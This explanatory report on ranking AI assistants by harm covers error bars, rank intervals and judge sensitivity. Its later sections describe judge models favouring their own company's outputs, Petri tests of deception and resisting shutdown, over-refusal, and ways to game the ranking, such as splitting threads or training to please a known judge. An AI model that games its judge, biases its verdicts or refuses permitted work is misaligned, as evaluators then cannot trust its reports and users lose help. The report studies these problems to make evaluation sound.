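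Whether to compare K and L by harm per conversation or per user-month depends on why K's users talk to it so often. If they have more questions, a user who switched from K to L would still hold 30 conversations a month and receive 0.36 harmful replies instead of 0.24, so K is the better choice. If K draws people back by encouraging them to depend on it, K causes some of the extra conversations, and harm per user-month is the fairer measure.

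Real figures also vary with the unit. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates that 0.15% of weekly users show explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent, and that the same share show signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT. But as a share of messages, the estimates are 0.05% for suicidal thoughts or intent and 0.03% for attachment. Part of the gap between the two message estimates may come from the definitions, since the one for suicide also includes implicit signs. All these figures measure users' condition, not harm caused by ChatGPT.

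### How certain the order is

Testing two assistants on the same prefixes makes their difference easier to detect, because some prefixes are hard for both. In *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024), Miller gives the variance of the difference between two average scores as:

Var(A − B) = Var(A) + Var(B) − 2 Cov(A, B)

The covariance is positive if the assistants tend to give harmful replies to the same prefixes. Suppose an analyst replays 10,000 prefixes from different users, and one assistant gives 100 harmful replies and the other 70, including 50 prefixes where both do. The difference is 0.30 percentage points. Treating the two sets of replies as independent gives a 95% interval of 0.05 to 0.55 points, while pairing them by prefix gives 0.14 to 0.46. If the logs come from separate conversations, the analyst can instead match users with similar histories and opening messages, but loose matches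 narrow the interval less.

The interval must also account for several prefixes coming from the same user. On a reading test with many questions about each passage, Miller found that accounting for the grouping tripled the standard error. *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (2026) extends paired and grouped comparisons to more than two models.

To show how uncertain the ranking is, the analyst can draw users at random with replacement, keep all of each user's conversations, and recalculate the ranking. Repeating this 1,000 times shows how often each assistant takes each place. If three assistants have totals of 0.14, 0.15 and 0.30, with independent standard errors of 0.01, 0.01 and 0.04, the assistant at 0.14 comes first in about 76% of the repeats and the one at 0.15 in about 24%. The assistant at 0.30 is almost always last.

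These shares roughly estimate the chance that each assistant holds each place, but they can mislead when assistants are equally harmful. If one of two equally harmful assistants leads by chance in the original sample, it will also lead in most of the repeats, so it can look clearly less harmful than the other. In simulations for *Rank Intervals for Leaderboards* (2026), Neuhof and Benjamini found that rank intervals from resampling covered the true ranks 98% of the time without ties but only 66% of the time with them.

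Their alternative is to test every pair of assistants and count the significant differences. An assistant's best place is one plus the number of assistants that are significantly safer. Its worst place is the total number of assistants minus the number that are significantly more harmful. In the example, the assistants at 0.14 and 0.15 would share places one and two, and the third would hold place three. The tests need a correction for the number of comparisons. Fifteen assistants form 105 pairs, so even if all were equally harmful, uncorrected tests at the 5% level would find about five false differences.

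With enough data, even a trivial difference becomes statistically significant. *Quantifying Ranking Uncertainty in LLM Benchmarks* (2026), also by Neuhof and Benjamini, therefore suggests setting a margin in advance and ranking one model above another only if the difference clearly exceeds it. The paper also shows that a ranking's certainty can depend on what the ranking is meant to cover. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects, 15 models had clearly distinct ranks when the statistical test treated every answer as a separate observation. When it treated the subjects as a sample from a wider range of possible subjects, the ranks overlapped, and three models could have held fourth place. An analyst who wants a harm ranking to hold for new kinds of conversation should likewise treat the topics as a sample, not just the conversations.

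Publishing bands instead of exact ranks avoids false precision. *Factors which influence the cardiac surgeon's decision not to operate on patients* describes how a British society of heart surgeons did this in 2003. The society reported only whether each surgeon met its standard, a death rate within the 99.99% confidence interval of the national average. *The Guardian* then requested surgeons' individual figures from hospitals and published them.

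### Which pairs keep their order

The ranking is uncertain because of random error and because it depends on the analyst's choice of severity weights, discount factor, horizon and judge. The analyst can check how much these choices matter by recalculating the ranking with different ones and listing the pairs whose order never changes.

The table does this for assistants A and B from the worked example and a third assistant, Z. Z behaves like A, except that at each turn its ordinary conversations escalate with probability 0.04 instead of 0.02 and stay ordinary with probability 0.76.

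| Setting | Harm with A | Harm with B | Harm with Z | Order, safest first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole conversation, γ = 1 | 0.14 | 0.49 | 0.27 | A, Z, B |
| B's harm counts half as much | 0.14 | 0.24 | 0.27 | A, B, Z |
| First five turns only | 0.076 | 0.073 | 0.149 | B, A, Z |
| Whole conversation, γ = 0.5 | 0.019 | 0.015 | 0.038 | B, A, Z |

The halved weight might apply if B's escalated turns contained a milder kind of harm. A is safer than Z in every row, so readers can rely on that result even if they disagree about the settings. B can come first, second or last. An honest report would state that A is safer than Z and that B's place depends on how much weight long runs of harm deserve. But a biased judge could reverse the order of A and Z. If it wrongly flagged 3% of A's harmless turns and none of Z's, A's measured harm would rise to 0.28.

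Rewording the judge's instructions can by itself change scores substantially. In *How Sensitive Are Safety Benchmarks to Judge Configuration Choices?* (2026), Zhang wrote 12 versions of the instructions, all with the same definition of harm, and had Claude Sonnet 4.6 use each to judge six models' replies to 400 harmful requests. The share of DeepSeek V3's replies judged harmful ranged from 13.3% to 37.5% across the versions.

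The order changed much less than the rates. Kendall's tau, which is 1 for identical orders and −1 for opposite ones, averaged 0.89 between wordings, or roughly one reversed pair of models out of 15. When the judge model varied as well, tau fell to 0.74, or about two reversed pairs. DeepSeek V3 ranked worst under all 12 wordings, but the order of GLM-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 was unstable.

Requests involving copyright caused most of the variation, with a range of 39.6 percentage points, compared with at most 5.4 for any other kind of harm. Separate rankings for each kind of harm would therefore show where the wording matters. Zhang had no human labels, so the study shows how much the results vary with the wording but not which wording is most accurate.

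### Judges that favour their own company's models

A judge that is lenient towards its own company's assistants can change their place in a ranking. In *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), Pombal, Rei and Martins found this favouritism even when the judge only had to answer yes or no to specific questions. On programming tasks with automatic tests, GPT-5 judged 97% of the criteria correctly but was still 20 times as likely to pass its own failures as those of unrelated models. On HealthBench, a test of medical conversations, favouritism changed models' scores by up to ten points. Taking the majority verdict of five judges from different model families reduced the favouritism but did not eliminate it.

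Favouritism is difficult to measure because a judge may prefer its own family's answers because they are better. In *Who Judges Matters*, Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026) separated the two explanations by comparing different judges' views of the same answers. In their head-to-head comparisons, the judge from the Yi family looked impartial because it gave Yi's answers 49.7% of its support, about the same as it gave other models on average, but the other three judges gave Yi's answers only 42.1%. All four families received between 3.4 and 8.4 percentage points of extra support from their own judge, although no model judged its own text. Text from a judge's own family was easier for it to predict, which may explain much of the preference.

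Hiding the assistants' names is therefore a weak safeguard. *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), a study of medical answers, reports that doing so removed only about 8% of the bias. However, *CAREBench* (2026), a test of child safety, found no strong sign of favouritism except when Gemini 3.1 Pro was the only judge.

Excluding each judge from scoring its own company's assistants would create another problem, because some assistants would face stricter panels than others. In Zhang's comparison of judges, the average harmful share was 14.2% with GLM-5 and 7.9% with Claude Sonnet 4.6, though the two also used different wordings. Before ranking the assistants, the analyst would have to adjust for how strictly each judge scores unrelated companies' assistants. Publishing each judge's ranking separately would also let readers see whether a company's assistants do better with its own judge.

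### The WildChat ranking

The closest existing work to a log-based ranking of assistants is a comparison by Sheahan and Carroll at OpenAI. They ran 10,000 WildChat prompts once through each of 15 models from four companies, then used GPT-5.4 Thinking to flag replies containing anything misaligned. They gave it no fixed list of faults because companies disagree about what content is acceptable. A model's score was the share of its replies that were flagged, so a minor lapse counted as much as a dangerous one.

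Sheahan and Carroll compared this ranking with scores from Petri, the tool in which one model tests another in invented situations. Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) describes a version that runs 181 scenarios with each of two testing models and has judges from three companies score every conversation. For the eleven models in both rankings, the rank correlation was 0.973, and 53 of the 55 pairs were in the same order.

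The agreement is striking because one test used single replies to ordinary messages from 2023 and 2024, while the other staged long conversations about matters such as deception and resisting shutdown. Sheahan and Carroll offer two explanations without choosing between them. Ordinary chats may reveal a general tendency towards safe behaviour that also applies in high-stakes situations. Alternatively, Petri's overall score may mostly reflect common faults, such as invented facts and badly judged refusals, in which case the agreement provides little evidence about rare, serious harm.

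Release dates may also explain part of the agreement, because newer models tended to do better on both tests. That would produce a high correlation even if neither test could distinguish models of the same age. The Petri scores came from a chart in Leike's *Alignment is not solved* (2026), which calls this kind of testing "very imperfect" but the best available. Sheahan and Carroll had to infer some of the models' names from their release dates.

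Changing the judge to OpenAI's o3 made little difference. The two rankings of all 15 models had a correlation of 0.971, and only five of the 105 pairs changed order. But both judges are OpenAI models, so this check can't rule out a bias towards OpenAI. Sheahan and Carroll acknowledge that their judge may be "marking its own homework", even though it wasn't told which model had written each reply.

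Agreement with real use was much weaker. For each of 18 kinds of misbehaviour, Sheahan and Carroll ranked five OpenAI models by their rates on WildChat and by their rates in real ChatGPT conversations. The average correlation between the two rankings was 0.57. Williams and colleagues used WildChat to predict which of two GPT-5-series models would misbehave less in real use, and were right 63.9% of the time. Guessing would be right half the time, so the public conversations are informative, but rankings based on them would often put two similar models in the wrong order. Models from different companies may differ more and be easier to rank. However, Williams and colleagues point out that WildChat consists of old ChatGPT conversations and may predict other companies' models less well.

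None of this validates a ranking by cumulative harm. Each model wrote one reply per prompt, so the ranking leaves out whatever the reply would have led to. The rates from real use were also shares of single replies, and a model could match them while keeping users in much longer harmful exchanges. Most WildChat conversations are very short, and OpenAI says that ChatGPT's safeguards can become less reliable in long interactions. If some assistants deteriorate faster than others, their order in short conversations may not hold in long ones. The 15-model comparison also used APIs instead of the finished products.

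A proper test would compare a predicted ranking with the total harm in complete conversations from several companies, scored by the same judges and standardised to the same mix of users. No company has published the data this would require.

### Improving the score without reducing harm

A ranking that influences sales or regulation gives companies a reason to improve their scores by any means. The simplest is to refuse more requests. Companies can also improve their scores by ending conversations early or turning away the users most likely to come to harm.

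Surgeons have faced similar incentives. In a survey described in *Public Reporting in Cardiothoracic Surgery*, 66% of heart surgeons in New York said they would be less likely to perform a bypass on a high-risk patient than to repair a torn aorta in a patient at equal risk. Only the bypass results were public. A developer could likewise improve its assistant's score by blocking conversations about mental health, which would leave some people without help.

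Standardising the user mix weakens this incentive, because an assistant no longer gains from having fewer high-risk users overall. It can still gain by turning away the most difficult users within each group. To discourage this, a ranking can count everyone who sends an opening message, including those the assistant turns away, and report how many users of each type the assistant rejects. Researchers could then survey the rejected users to find out what happened to them.

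Harm per conversation is especially easy to manipulate, because a developer can lower it by splitting conversations. Suppose B's developer leaves its replies unchanged but moves the user to a new thread after every escalated turn, and users continue there exactly as before. The same 488 harmful turns are now spread over about 1,463 conversations instead of 1,000, so harm per conversation falls from 0.49 to 0.33. Each user still receives as much harm, so harm per user-month stays the same, and following users across threads and sessions reveals the manipulation.

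Hospital statistics suggest that such follow-up can change rankings. *Comparing hospital mortality* ranked Norwegian hospitals by deaths within 30 days of admission. When the count included deaths after discharge and allowed for transfers between hospitals, 14% to 17% of hospitals moved substantially in the rankings for heart attack and stroke. For assistants, follow-up within one company's logs still misses users who move to a competitor.

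Some changes that lower a score are real improvements. OpenAI added reminders to take breaks during long sessions and began moving sensitive conversations to safer models. If users then receive better replies, or stop before a conversation becomes harmful, the lower score reflects less harm. Ranking the whole product, rather than each model separately, keeps the original models from looking safer merely because their hardest conversations went elsewhere.

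Measuring benefit as well as harm shows when an assistant refuses too much. The measure could include the share of legitimate requests that the assistant fulfils, the accuracy of its answers, and whether distressed users receive useful support. If one assistant is less harmful than another and at least as helpful, it should rank higher. If it is less harmful but less helpful, readers need to see both results. OpenAI did a limited check of this kind on its safety summaries, which help ChatGPT recognise risks that become clear only over time. Users had no meaningful preference between everyday replies with and without the summaries.

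Developers could also train an assistant to score well with a known judge, for instance by teaching it to add warnings that raise its score but that users ignore. Independent evaluators can make this harder by choosing the conversations themselves, changing the judges without notice, and having people read a random sample of the replies that the judges passed.
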